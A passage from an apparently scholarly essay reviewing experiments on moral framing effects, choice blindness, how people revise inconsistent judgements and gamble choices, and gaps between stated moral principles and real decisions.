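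Order affected the case judgements of all three main groups similarly, but it shifted philosophers' acceptance of the principle by 16 percentage points, more than twice as far as any other group's and in the opposite direction. A likely reason is that philosophers tried harder to match the principle to the judgements they had just made. Participants who saw the means cases first were more likely to rate means and side-effect killings the same (70 per cent compared with 54 per cent in one set of cases), and a philosopher who has just done so has a reason to reject a principle that distinguishes them. If this explanation is right, training made philosophers' answers more coherent with one another but no less dependent on order. An analyst who finds that a person's principle matches her case judgements perfectly might have found an equally good match with a different principle if the cases had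 come in another order.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) repeated the comparison using the trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. Philosophers were again as susceptible as other academics. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to think about variants of the case and different ways of describing it, did not help. Participants who were familiar with the problem, said they already had a stable opinion about it or claimed expertise on it were no less susceptible.

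### How large the effects are

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis by McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), is the most thorough summary of experiments like the disease problem. It pooled the results of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Every experiment compared a positive description of the options, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one. In studies that compared groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of the people in one group approve of an option, an effect of that size would raise approval to about 69 per cent in the other group.

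The true effect is probably smaller, because journals tend to publish striking results. Small studies with weak effects were missing from the data, and unusually many results were only just statistically significant. When McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have found, the average effect fell to 0.22, which would raise approval from 50 to about 59 per cent. This correction is rough because it fills the gaps with mirror images of the published studies.

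The effect was about as strong for students as for other people, and online as in the laboratory. But about 85 per cent of the group comparisons used the disease problem or a variation on it, so the average may not apply to other moral questions. Demaree-Cotton left the problem out of her own review because respondents in the original version say which programme they favour, not which one is morally right. Framing does not always matter, even in questions about medical care. Luptáková (2025), in *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, asked 389 people in the United Kingdom which groups of patients should receive care, and found no robust effect of changing the assumed status quo.

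### Whether framing makes moral judgements unreliable

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. His argument, from 2008, has five steps:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions need support from other beliefs.
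2. Wherever framing changes people's intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing changes people's moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. In those circumstances, therefore, moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but objects to the second. If a different wording would change only one verdict in ten thousand, framing would affect people's intuitions but give them no reason to doubt those intuitions. Whether they have reason for doubt depends on how likely they would have been to reach the opposite verdict under the other version.

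Demaree-Cotton estimates the chance of a different verdict from the gap between groups. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man selling a car lies about a defect to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend, depending on the version. When the stranger version came first, 88 per cent of participants rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger. When the friend version came first, 66 per cent did. From this 22-point gap, Demaree-Cotton concludes that 78 per cent of people would have given the same verdict in either order. Across all the studies in her review that found an effect, the average proportion giving the same verdict was 80 per cent. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of a different verdict, well below the 45 per cent chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is too high for a belief to be justified.

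Her estimate is too optimistic in one respect, a criticism McDonald and colleagues also make, because the difference between groups gives only the minimum share of people who would change their verdict. In the car experiment, 12 per cent of participants in one order and 34 per cent in the other did not rate the lie to a friend as worse, so at least 22 per cent would have changed their verdict with the order. If nobody would have given that answer in both orders, 46 per cent would have changed their verdict and only 54 per cent would have kept it.

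Other considerations favour her. Her average leaves out the comparisons that found no effect, and including them would have lowered it. If framing changes the verdicts of 20 per cent of people, and half of them see each version, then framing alone makes about 10 per cent of answers wrong, because each of these people is right under one of the versions. She also points out that most of the experiments used strange and difficult dilemmas. Research on non-moral choices suggests that framing matters less when people hold strong opinions, so it should have less effect on a question such as whether torturing a child is wrong. But a real decision may involve several frames at once, and she acknowledges that nobody had studied how they combine.

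In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) grants for the sake of argument that most verdicts survive reframing, but warns that a stable verdict may still be wrong. His main objection is that framing also changes how strongly people hold a view. In one experiment, people judged whether someone should stop a trolley by dropping a man through a trapdoor. Average approval on a six-point scale was 3.24 when the most acceptable dilemmas came first and 2.12 when the least acceptable came first. Both averages are on the disapproving side, but the first is close to neutral. Each group had only 25 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

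How strongly people hold their moral views matters whenever those views conflict. Andow imagines John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim welfare benefits without a legal right to them and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly only about the first and Jane only about the second, so they would probably design different benefits systems. Andow suggests that philosophers could avoid the problem by relying on their verdicts and ignoring how strong those verdicts feel. Someone estimating the weights a person gives her values cannot ignore strength, because that is what they are trying to measure.

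Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion therefore seems right for close calls on unfamiliar dilemmas, where a single unsupported answer is weak evidence of what someone values. The experiments give much less reason to doubt firm views on familiar questions. People's judgements about which considerations matter may also be more stable than their judgements about what to do. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* tested for order effects on judgements about which considerations matter, and Dabbagh (2021) defends intuitionism by appealing to the stability of these judgements. The kidney respondent might change her mind about a particular drinker when the wording changes, yet agree under every wording that responsibility matters to some extent.

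### Who decides that a difference is irrelevant

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the two versions are morally equivalent, which researchers usually decide before anyone answers. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" may suggest that at least 200 will survive, while "400 people will die" rules out any more survivors, so some respondents may have thought they were judging different programmes. Changing a single word can also change the question. *Wording effects in moral judgments* found that people more readily called an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". A person can consistently think that an act was wrong but that the agent was not to blame, for example because the agent was badly misinformed.

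A more contested pair of wordings comes from an experiment by Tobia et al., who used one of Bernard Williams's examples. A traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot a group of captives. The captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one captive himself. Some participants read about Jim, and the others read the same story with "you" in his place. Among people without philosophical training, 53 per cent of those who read about Jim thought he was obliged to shoot, but only 19 per cent of those who read the "you" version thought they were. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9 per cent for Jim and 36 per cent for "you".

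Sinnott-Armstrong treats the change of person as irrelevant, because if Jim has a duty to shoot, so does anyone else in exactly the same position. Demaree-Cotton replies that readers are not in exactly that position, because they know things about themselves that the story does not mention about Jim. They may know that they have never held a gun, or that they would never recover from killing someone. These facts could affect whether they would succeed and how much harm they would suffer, and both seem morally relevant.

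Demaree-Cotton is right that the two versions give readers different information, but this does not easily explain the results. If knowing more about oneself weakens the duty to shoot, it should not strengthen that duty for philosophers, unless they made quite different assumptions about Jim or themselves. A better experiment would tell everyone that the person holding the gun is a competent shot and would recover from the shock. If the gap between the versions then disappeared, the difference in information probably caused it; otherwise, the pronoun would be a more plausible cause.

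Respondents can also help to decide whether two wordings describe the same case. The kidney respondent might say that she reads "an alcoholic" as someone who still drinks and "a patient with a history of alcohol dependence" as someone who has stopped. Her different answers would then be consistent, and the survey's wording would be at fault. But a respondent can invent such a distinction afterwards to defend herself, so it is safer to ask what each phrase means to her before she learns that her answers conflict.

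### A survey that reversed people's answers

People can also defend moral answers that they never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed this with a paper survey that changed while participants were filling it in. They approached 160 people in a park in Sweden. About half rated 12 general moral principles, and the others rated 12 statements about current issues, from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). The trick worked as follows:

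1. The researchers lightly glued a slip of paper to the first page. It carried the original statements and hid reversed versions of some of them on the page underneath. For example, the slip said that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden, and the page said that it ought to be permitted.
2. The participant rated the statements and folded the first page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second.
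3. A stickier patch on the back of the clipboard caught the slip and held it there.
4. When the participant turned back to the first page, the ratings had not changed, but some of them now stood next to the opposite statements.
5. The researcher asked the participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the researcher also summed up each one, for example by asking "so you do agree that" surveillance ought to be permitted?

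Participants noticed about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed issues straight away. In a debriefing, the researchers asked increasingly direct questions about whether anything had seemed odd. Including the reversals that participants then claimed to have suspected, the totals rose to 44 per cent for principles and 50 per cent for issues. Overall, 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Those who noticed a problem nearly always thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

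Many participants also defended the new answer. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. For 53 per cent of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the original view. The reversals that participants missed were not trivial, moving their position by 4.4 points on average.

However, accepting a reversal isn't always a contradiction. One statement was that protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important than promoting their welfare, and its reversal was that welfare is more important. Someone who thinks the two matter equally could disagree with both. This doesn't apply to the surveillance statements, since few people could think the same practice ought to be both forbidden and permitted.

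### Voters in Argentina

Hall and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". In an earlier political study in Sweden, some participants also changed how they intended to vote after the researchers reversed their answers. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried to repeat this before Argentina's 2015 presidential election.

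In the first experiment, trained magicians interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires and secretly swapped their questionnaires for altered ones. Participants noticed 40 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain. The magicians then added up the answers and told each person that they favoured the candidate they opposed. None of those who had a preferred candidate switched. Some said they had strong feelings against the other party, and others said the questions had missed what mattered to them.

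The second experiment was online, and 3,106 people completed it. The program showed most of them four of their earlier answers, after moving two to the other side of the scale. They left 55 per cent of the altered answers uncorrected. Even so, only 5 per cent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of a control group whose answers the program had not altered, and chance could easily explain the difference. A reversed opinion on one policy may not matter much to someone who chooses a candidate for other reasons.

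The online participants also rated their confidence in each of the four answers. Ratings averaged 74 out of 100 for altered answers they left uncorrected, and 80 for unaltered answers about equally close to the middle of the scale. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that people can detect a reversal without being aware of it. A simpler possibility is that some participants had doubts but didn't think the doubts were worth acting on.

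### Weak attitudes, poor memory or trust in the form

In both countries, people caught more reversals when they felt strongly, as we would expect if people miss reversals because their attitudes are weak. In Argentina, voters also noticed more changes on the issues central to their side, which were social programmes and the distribution of wealth for government supporters and corruption for opposition voters. But the reversals moved strong answers further than mild ones, which may have made them easier to spot. Weak attitudes are also not the whole explanation, since the Swedish participants missed 31 per cent of the reversals of answers at the very end of the scale.

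Poor memory probably contributes, because few people can remember a dozen ratings exactly. But participants did not need to remember their ratings to notice that they disagreed with the sentence they had just read aloud. Forgetting explains why the reversed answer did not look unfamiliar, but not why so many people then argued for it.

Trust in the form could explain that. The rating was in the participant's own handwriting, and the researcher repeated it back as the participant's view. Participants could reasonably believe such a record and then look for the reasons they must have had. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. This reduces the pressure to please the researcher, but it does not make the form seem less trustworthy. The lower confidence in Argentina also fits this explanation,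 since people may go along with a record that does not feel quite right.

The three causes probably work together, so that people trust the form over their own view when that view is weak or complicated. A researcher could separate the causes by asking the same question on a blank form a week later. If people returned to their original answers, they had mostly been trusting the form. If they kept the reversed answers, the false feedback had changed their minds, at least for a while.

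Either way, a fluent explanation of an answer is weak evidence that the person held that view before she was asked. If a clerical error reversed the kidney respondent's principle and an interviewer read it back to her, she might sincerely defend it. The interviewer would catch many such errors by asking her to state the principle again before showing her the record.

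## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

A person who sees her conflicting answers side by side can change one of them, defend both or leave the conflict alone. The psychologist Milton Rokeach was among the first to study what people do when the conflict is between their values. He reported in *Faith, Hope and Bigotry* (1970) that religious Americans often held a social outlook at odds with the compassion taught in the Sermon on the Mount. In experiments he published between 1971 and 1973, he tried to change people's values by making them aware of a similar conflict in themselves.

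### Freedom and equality

Students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality and happiness, by how important they were. The experimental group then saw the average ranking of earlier students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. The researchers commented that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. They also showed the group that supporters of civil rights ranked equality higher than opponents did. Students compared these results with their own rankings and rated how satisfied they were with them. A control group ranked the values without seeing any of this.

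Rokeach reported that, more than a year later, the experimental group had raised equality in their rankings more than the control group had. The experimental group had also become more favourable to civil rights, and more of them than of the control group had answered a letter inviting them to join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The letter arrived months after the session, so politeness to the researchers does not easily explain the replies.

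It is less clear that the students were correcting an inconsistency, because people can rank freedom above equality without contradicting themselves. The ranking conflicts only with a separate standard, that other people's freedom matters as much as one's own. The researchers supplied both that standard and the direction of the change.

William Jennings Brown Jr. tested the procedure in a thesis at the same university. In one version he replaced freedom with happiness, and students still ranked equality higher over the next six weeks. In another he also replaced the reference to civil rights, and those students did not differ significantly from a control group on any measure. Rokeach had thought the procedure itself caused the change, whatever values it used. Brown suggested instead that mentioning civil rights made students feel selfish. The two explanations overlap, since feeling selfish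 may be how a student notices that she has fallen short of a standard she accepts. A version that criticised students for neglecting freedom would help distinguish the explanations. If it moved rankings just as far toward freedom, the students were probably following the researchers' lead.

### Rules for gambles that people endorse and then break

Later experiments let participants choose both the standard and the direction of any correction. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied choices between gambles, using 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University. They count a choice that breaks a rule as a mistake if the person would not stand by it once she understood the rule and what it implied for her choices. This is close to Gilboa's test of rationality. The experiment had three stages:

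1. Participants looked at 18 rules and decided, for each one, whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Six were standard axioms of decision theory. Another six, the "control axioms", required the opposite, and the rest were meaningless. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, so participants judged each rule without knowing the prizes.
2. Participants made 33 choices between gambles with prizes of up to $30. The researchers picked gambles that had led people to break the axioms in earlier studies.
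3. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule she had endorsed, she saw the rule and the choices on one screen. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

At the end, the researchers paid each participant for one decision chosen at random from any stage, so a participant could lose money by endorsing a rule she disliked.

One axiom concerns irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a black gamble offers a 20 per cent chance of $10, a grey one a 40 per cent chance of $6, and a white one a 20 per cent chance of $7. Under the axiom, someone who picks black from all three should still pick black if white is removed. But some people switch to grey, because white is plainly worse than black and its presence can make black look more attractive. The control axiom would instead require anyone who picked black from all three to switch when white is removed.

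About 85 per cent of participants endorsed each real axiom, compared with about 10 per cent for the control axioms. Endorsing an axiom did not help people follow it. Participants broke axioms they had endorsed 30 per cent of the time and axioms they had not endorsed 24 per cent of the time, a difference that chance could explain.

The table shows what people did about rules they had both endorsed and broken. It leaves out a few cases in which people changed both their endorsement and their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

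| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Make the same choice when the same question returns | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Do not switch because an option you rejected has gone | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
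| Branch independence | Ignore an outcome that both gambles share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Do not switch because both gambles are mixed with the same third gamble | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Choose the gamble with the better chance of reaching each prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six control axioms | The opposite | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

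When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard axiom by changing one or the other, they changed their choices 79 per cent of the time and dropped the axiom the rest of the time. With a control axiom, they changed their choices only 36 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the standard axioms are mistakes by people's own standards, but they warn against extending this conclusion to all violations.

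### Which rules people correct their choices to fit

The totals combine axioms with very different results. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data in *Reconsidering mistakes*, giving each person equal weight regardless of how many violations they had committed and comparing each axiom with its own control. People corrected their choices significantly more often for the real axiom than for its control in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

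For the other four axioms, the comparison is sometimes too weak to support any conclusion. People who broke the consistency rule nearly always corrected their choices, but the control version produced only seven violations. The result for independence is more informative. Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested that axiom online with 500 people, who corrected their choices in 31 per cent of violations of the axiom and 31 per cent of violations of its opposite.

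Bayle and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 451 Americans, which tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Participants again corrected more of their violations of the real rule than of its opposite, but the average rates were only 21 and 7 per cent, compared with 71 and 17 per cent in the original laboratory experiment. Many online participants probably misunderstood the rules or paid little attention, since 51 per cent of them endorsed the opposite rule, compared with 12 per cent in the laboratory.

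Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but fail to see how they have broken complicated ones. Independence, dominance and branch independence all involved mixtures of gambles, which are hard to follow. But people may also understand a complicated rule and reject it. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that violations of independence persisted after participants read arguments for the rule.

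If complexity is the problem, simpler rules should lead to more corrections. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) broke the independence axiom into six simpler rules and tested them with hypothetical retirement investment decisions. When two of a student's answers broke a rule, the program showed them together and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two cases. The 237 Cornell University students who took part twice made 22 per cent of the possible inconsistencies at the start and 8 per cent at the end of the second session. Cycles in their choices fell from 38 to 5 per cent of those possible.

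These results favour the complexity explanation, with one exception. Students did not become more consistent with a rule against considering what might have happened instead, possibly because they cared about those alternatives.

### When people keep the choice and reject the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. The nonsensical control rules may have made the real ones look better, and Nielsen and Rehbeck asked only people who had endorsed an axiom to reconsider their violations of it. Herweg and colleagues therefore left out the control rules, called each axiom a "choice assistant" and let everyone review all their choices, including choices that violated no axiom.

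The researchers also picked gambles that give people a reason to break the axioms. In one pair, both gambles offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second a 38 per cent chance. Both pay nothing otherwise. The first is better by the dominance rule. However, the same random number from 1 to 100 decides what both gambles pay, and for 20 of those numbers the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who expects to regret missing the €30 may prefer the second.

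The main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms. The share who initially endorsed an axiom ranged from 40 per cent for branch independence to 83 per cent for dominance. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. Of the violations they could classify, 70 per cent were intentional.

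That figure depends heavily on people who did not want an axiom to choose for them at either the beginning or the end, who account for 118 of the 167 cases classified as intentional. Some surely rejected the axiom on principle. Others may have agreed with it but preferred to make their own decisions, and any of them who clicked through the last stage without changing anything would count as breaking the axiom on purpose.

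The remaining 49 cases are clearer, because these people first endorsed the axiom and then dropped it after seeing their choices. In another 71 cases, people kept their endorsement and corrected their choices. So when people had endorsed an axiom and then settled the conflict, they gave up the axiom in about 41 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Both studies therefore contain many genuine mistakes and many considered exceptions, in proportions that depend on the gambles and on who gets to reconsider.

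The layout of the gambles also affected people's choices. Herweg and colleagues showed 112 more people each gamble's prizes listed in order of size, and nobody broke the dominance rule, which 52 per cent had broken at least once in the main experiment. For the other three axioms, most of the violations the researchers could classify were still intentional.

### What carries over from gambles to morals

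These participants were choosing what would be best for themselves, and no one else stood to lose anything, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would revise a moral judgement. The axioms also apply to every choice, whereas the kidney respondent's principle may have exceptions she has not yet put into words.

The method is easier to transfer, and Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using it to study views about fairness. Before seeing any patients, a respondent could decide whether to let a rule that ignores past behaviour choose between them for her. She would also consider the opposite rule, which always counts past behaviour against a patient. If she endorsed both, she probably misunderstood the task. Rejecting the first rule would be harder to interpret, because she might agree with the principle but think a person should look at every case.

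In all three gamble experiments that compared them, people who endorsed a rule broke it about as often as people who did not. Sincere agreement with a moral principle may be an equally poor guide to what someone will choose.

### Two moral cases on one screen

*Fallible but improvable* gives more direct evidence about moral judgements. People rated pairs of equivalent cases, and in 62 per cent of the pairs they gave the two cases different ratings. They then answered again in one of three conditions. One group saw the cases separately, as before, and another saw both cases of each pair on one screen. The third also saw the cases together, but first looked at their earlier ratings and said whether these were consistent.

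Across all three groups, people fully resolved 46 per cent of their initial inconsistencies and reduced another 17 per cent. They left 30 per cent unchanged and made 7 per cent worse. Each person also had an inconsistency score from 0 to 25, which was the sum of the gaps between their paired ratings.

| Second round | Inconsistencies fully resolved | Average score, first round | Average score, second round | Average reduction per person |
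|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately again | 38% | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% |
| Cases shown together | 52% | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% |
| Shown together after a question about consistency | 51% | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% |

Noise alone would produce some of these resolutions. A person who rated two equivalent cases differently because she misclicked would probably rate them the same the next time, without having reconsidered anything. But noise should also make some consistent pairs inconsistent, so it cannot easily explain why the average score across all pairs fell in every group. Answering a second time seems to have made people more consistent even when nobody pointed out a conflict.

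Seeing the cases together helped further. The difference between 23 and 38 per cent is statistically significant, although small (0.27 standard deviations). The difference between 38 and 48 per cent is not significant, so the study does not establish that the question about consistency added anything. The two groups also resolved almost the same share of their inconsistencies.

People who openly recognised an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but people could also reduce one without recognising it first. An interviewer who wants the kidney respondent to reconsider may therefore achieve as much by showing her two similar patients side by side as by asking whether she has been consistent.

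Showing cases together also makes it easy to look consistent. A participant can give both the same number because they appear on the same screen, without deciding what she thinks of either. Her inconsistency score would fall as far as if she had thought carefully, whether or not she moved towards the better of her two judgements. In Barak-Corren and colleagues' study of trolley cases, seeing the cases together led people to reject a principle that many philosophers defend.

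### How one case can change a principle

In all of these pairs, one judgement about a case conflicts with another. In *A single counterexample leads to moral belief revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) studied conflicts between a judgement about a case and a principle. Their participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, roughly that one should do whatever saves the most lives. They then considered a dilemma in which most people think doing so would be wrong. Afterwards they agreed with the principle less, and the change lasted several hours.

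This reverses the usual result for gambles, where people more often kept the rule and changed the choice. One likely reason is that Horne and colleagues deliberately used a case on which nearly everyone has a firm view, while many choices between gambles are close. People may generally give up whichever side they hold less firmly. A weaker endorsement can also mean that a participant still accepts the principle for most cases but has realised it needs an exception. Several hours is too short to show that anyone's values have changed for good.

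### Spotting inconsistency in other people

In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptáková, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) report two online experiments with representative samples of the UK population (814 and 1,623 people). In both, participants were more likely to recognise inconsistency in another person's moral judgements than in their own. The first experiment found the same for non-moral judgements, so a wish to seem moral is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

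The second experiment tested three explanations. One explanation was that people protect their own answers through motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards the conclusion they want. Earlier research suggests that people do this less when they have to justify their judgements to others, but making participants more accountable had no effect. Another explanation was that people examine others' answers more carefully. Participants did spend longer on others' answers, but this explained only a small part of the difference.

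The last explanation is that people know why they gave their own answers but can only guess at someone else's reasons. So they may see an inconsistency where the other person had a relevant distinction in mind. If so, people should be less confident when they assess others, but Luptáková and colleagues did not find support for this. Confidence is only an indirect measure of insight, though, because people can be confident in a wrong guess about someone's reasons.

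According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers see their results as a reason to ask other people to scrutinise our moral views. This seems a sensible way to detect possible conflicts, but the person who holds the views still has to say whether a conflict is real.

### The dispute over consistency reasoning

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think that people often change their moral views the way the Norwegian family did when they decided to protect Jan Baalsrud. Campbell and Kumar call this "consistency reasoning". A person reacts differently to two cases but cannot find a morally relevant difference between them. Because people want to treat like cases alike, she feels pressure to revise whichever reaction she finds harder to defend.

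In their 2022 book *A Better Ape*, Kumar and Campbell use this process to help explain moral progress. For example, when people learn that women do well in high-status jobs, they may no longer see any difference that justifies excluding women, and so revise their view that exclusion is acceptable. Kumar and Campbell maintain that there is plenty of evidence that people change their moral opinions through such reasoning.

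Rehren and Blunden (2024) found in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that this evidence consists of three papers on order effects. People judge the Switch trolley case more harshly after considering the Push case. Campbell and Kumar infer that these people see no relevant difference between the two cases and so treat them alike.

None of the three papers tested that explanation, and other explanations also fit the results. Judging one dilemma may draw attention to a causal structure that people then look for in the next, or people may treat the first case as evidence about the second. The effects are also small. In one experiment, judging Push first moved ratings of Switch by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Kumar and Campbell want to explain larger historical changes, in which people reversed their views about slavery or gay marriage. Many small changes could add up to a reversal,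 but only if people reason like this regularly and the changes last. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that shows either.

The historical argument has further problems. If a population becomes better informed and more tolerant over several decades, the people who learned the new facts may not be the ones who changed their moral views. Those who did both may have become tolerant first and then taken an interest in other groups. Learning about people's suffering can also change attitudes through sympathy or guilt, without anyone comparing cases.

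*Fallible but improvable* partly answers the complaint about relevance. It tested whether people bring their judgements of equivalent cases closer together, and they did so more when they could compare the cases directly, as Campbell and Kumar would predict. But the complaint about size still applies. The average gap between paired ratings fell from about 1.0 to 0.7 points among people who saw the cases separately again, and from 1.0 to 0.6 among those who saw them together. The experiment was also too short to show whether the changes lasted. Consistency reasoning therefore plausibly explains how people adjust some judgements when shown two cases, but there is little evidence that it often overturns a firm moral view.

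### Whether a revised answer was a mistake

People who revise an answer after being shown an inconsistency may understand the conflict better, but they may also be trying to please the experimenter. Pointing out an inconsistency suggests that something is wrong, even when the wording is neutral and people can leave their answers unchanged. Experimenters who treat a revision as the correction of a mistake are assuming that it came from better understanding.

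Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the pressure students felt to change their answers by also inviting them to reconsider pairs that were already consistent. Students revised 1.9 per cent of the consistent pairs and 46 per cent of the inconsistent ones. The invitation alone therefore rarely led students to change an answer, and random variation explains few of the revisions. However, students who wanted to look rational would produce the same pattern, because they would feel pressure to change only the answers that conflicted.

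Control axioms can detect a tendency to accept any rule that a researcher presents, but they may miss participants who accept only the sensible rules because they guess that the researcher approves of those and not the absurd ones. However, Slovic and Tversky's participants rarely changed their choices even after reading arguments for doing so, which suggests that people do not always do what they think the researcher wants.

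In their online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave participants a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent. If people revised mainly because they understood the axiom better, one would expect those with higher scores to side with it more often. Some people with lower scores may have deferred to the rule because they were unsure of themselves. But this is only a correlation, and they may equally have found the axiom more convincing.

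Tiredness has the opposite effect, because tired people leave mistakes uncorrected. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31 per cent of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of letting a rule decide. They endorsed more rules and so had more conflicts to review, and the share they left in place rose from 33 to 65 per cent. An unrevised answer at the end of a long session is therefore weak evidence of a considered view.

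People who revise their answers sincerely can still change the wrong one. Suppose the kidney respondent cares deeply about personal responsibility and said "never" without thinking about drinkers. When she sees the conflict, she may withdraw her choices because the principle sounds more respectable. Her answers would then be consistent but would represent her values less well than before. Hall and colleagues' experiment with altered questionnaires shows how readily people accept even a false record of their views.

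Asking why she changed her mind would help, though people can invent reasons afterwards. A better check is to wait a few weeks and show her new pairs of patients without reminding her of the principle. Benjamin and colleagues invited students back two to four weeks later but repeated the whole procedure, so the low rate of inconsistency at the end does not show how long the first corrections lasted. If she ignores drinking in the new pairs, her revision has probably become part of how she decides. If she passes over the drinkers again, she may have changed her choices when she should have revised the principle, or she may accept the principle but find it hard to apply. An interviewer could then ask her to defend the new choices before mentioning the principle.

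## Comparing what people say with what they do

If the kidney respondent defends her principle on a hospital committee and then votes against every heavy drinker, that inconsistency is harder to interpret than one between two survey answers. She gave both survey answers in the same setting, with similar information and nothing at stake for herself. When she votes, the setting, the information and the stakes may all differ from when she stated her principle.

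She may have acted against her own judgement of what was best, which is called weakness of will. Perhaps she thought the drinker should get the kidney but gave in when a senior colleague objected. Following the principle may also have risked more than she expected, such as damage to the hospital's reputation if the transplant failed. She may have stated the principle because it sounds fair, and shown her real view only when she voted. She may have found facts in the committee's files that she had not considered, such as a patient's missed appointments. Or she may never have stated her principle fully, and by "never" she meant "never, unless the patient is still drinking".

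The principle represents her values better than the votes do if she gave in to pressure, but not if she wanted to look fair. An analyst who infers her preferences only from her choices would trust the votes in both cases.

Personal gain is one reason people's actions differ from what they say they would do. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), people chose between making money and sparing someone else pain. They were more willing to harm the other person for profit when the choice was real than when they only imagined it.

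### One mouse or five

What people say and what they do can also differ when they have nothing to gain from the choice. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked 208 students to rate how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several in ten imaginary dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory individually and made a real decision. They saw a cage with five mice and another with one mouse, both connected to an electric shock machine. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered shocks, but the students learned this only afterwards. A second group of 83 students rated the same dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said what they would do.

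In the second group, 34 per cent said they would not press the button, but only 16 per cent of the students who faced real mice refrained. The researchers suggest that people may misjudge situations they have never experienced, or that a wish to appear virtuous may influence hypothetical answers more than real choices.

The ratings predicted the imagined choice but not the real one. For each extra point of approval on the five-point scale, the odds of choosing to shock the single mouse were 2.14 times as high in the imagined version. In the real version they were 1.35 times as high, which was not statistically significant. Measures of empathy and psychopathic traits did not predict the real choice either.

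However, the ratings did predict how students felt. Those who approved less of sacrificing one for several had more doubts about their decision and felt more uncomfortable making it, though most of them still pressed the button. Their discomfort, which a record of their choices alone would not show, suggests that they still cared about not harming the single mouse. Ross similarly thought that people feel compunction when they rightly override a duty.

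It is less clear how real the decision seemed to the students. On average, they said they had been 55 per cent certain that no shocks would follow. Leaving out the 12 who were completely certain did not change the main results, but many others may have acted in the hope that the machine was harmless.

### The dispute over the null result

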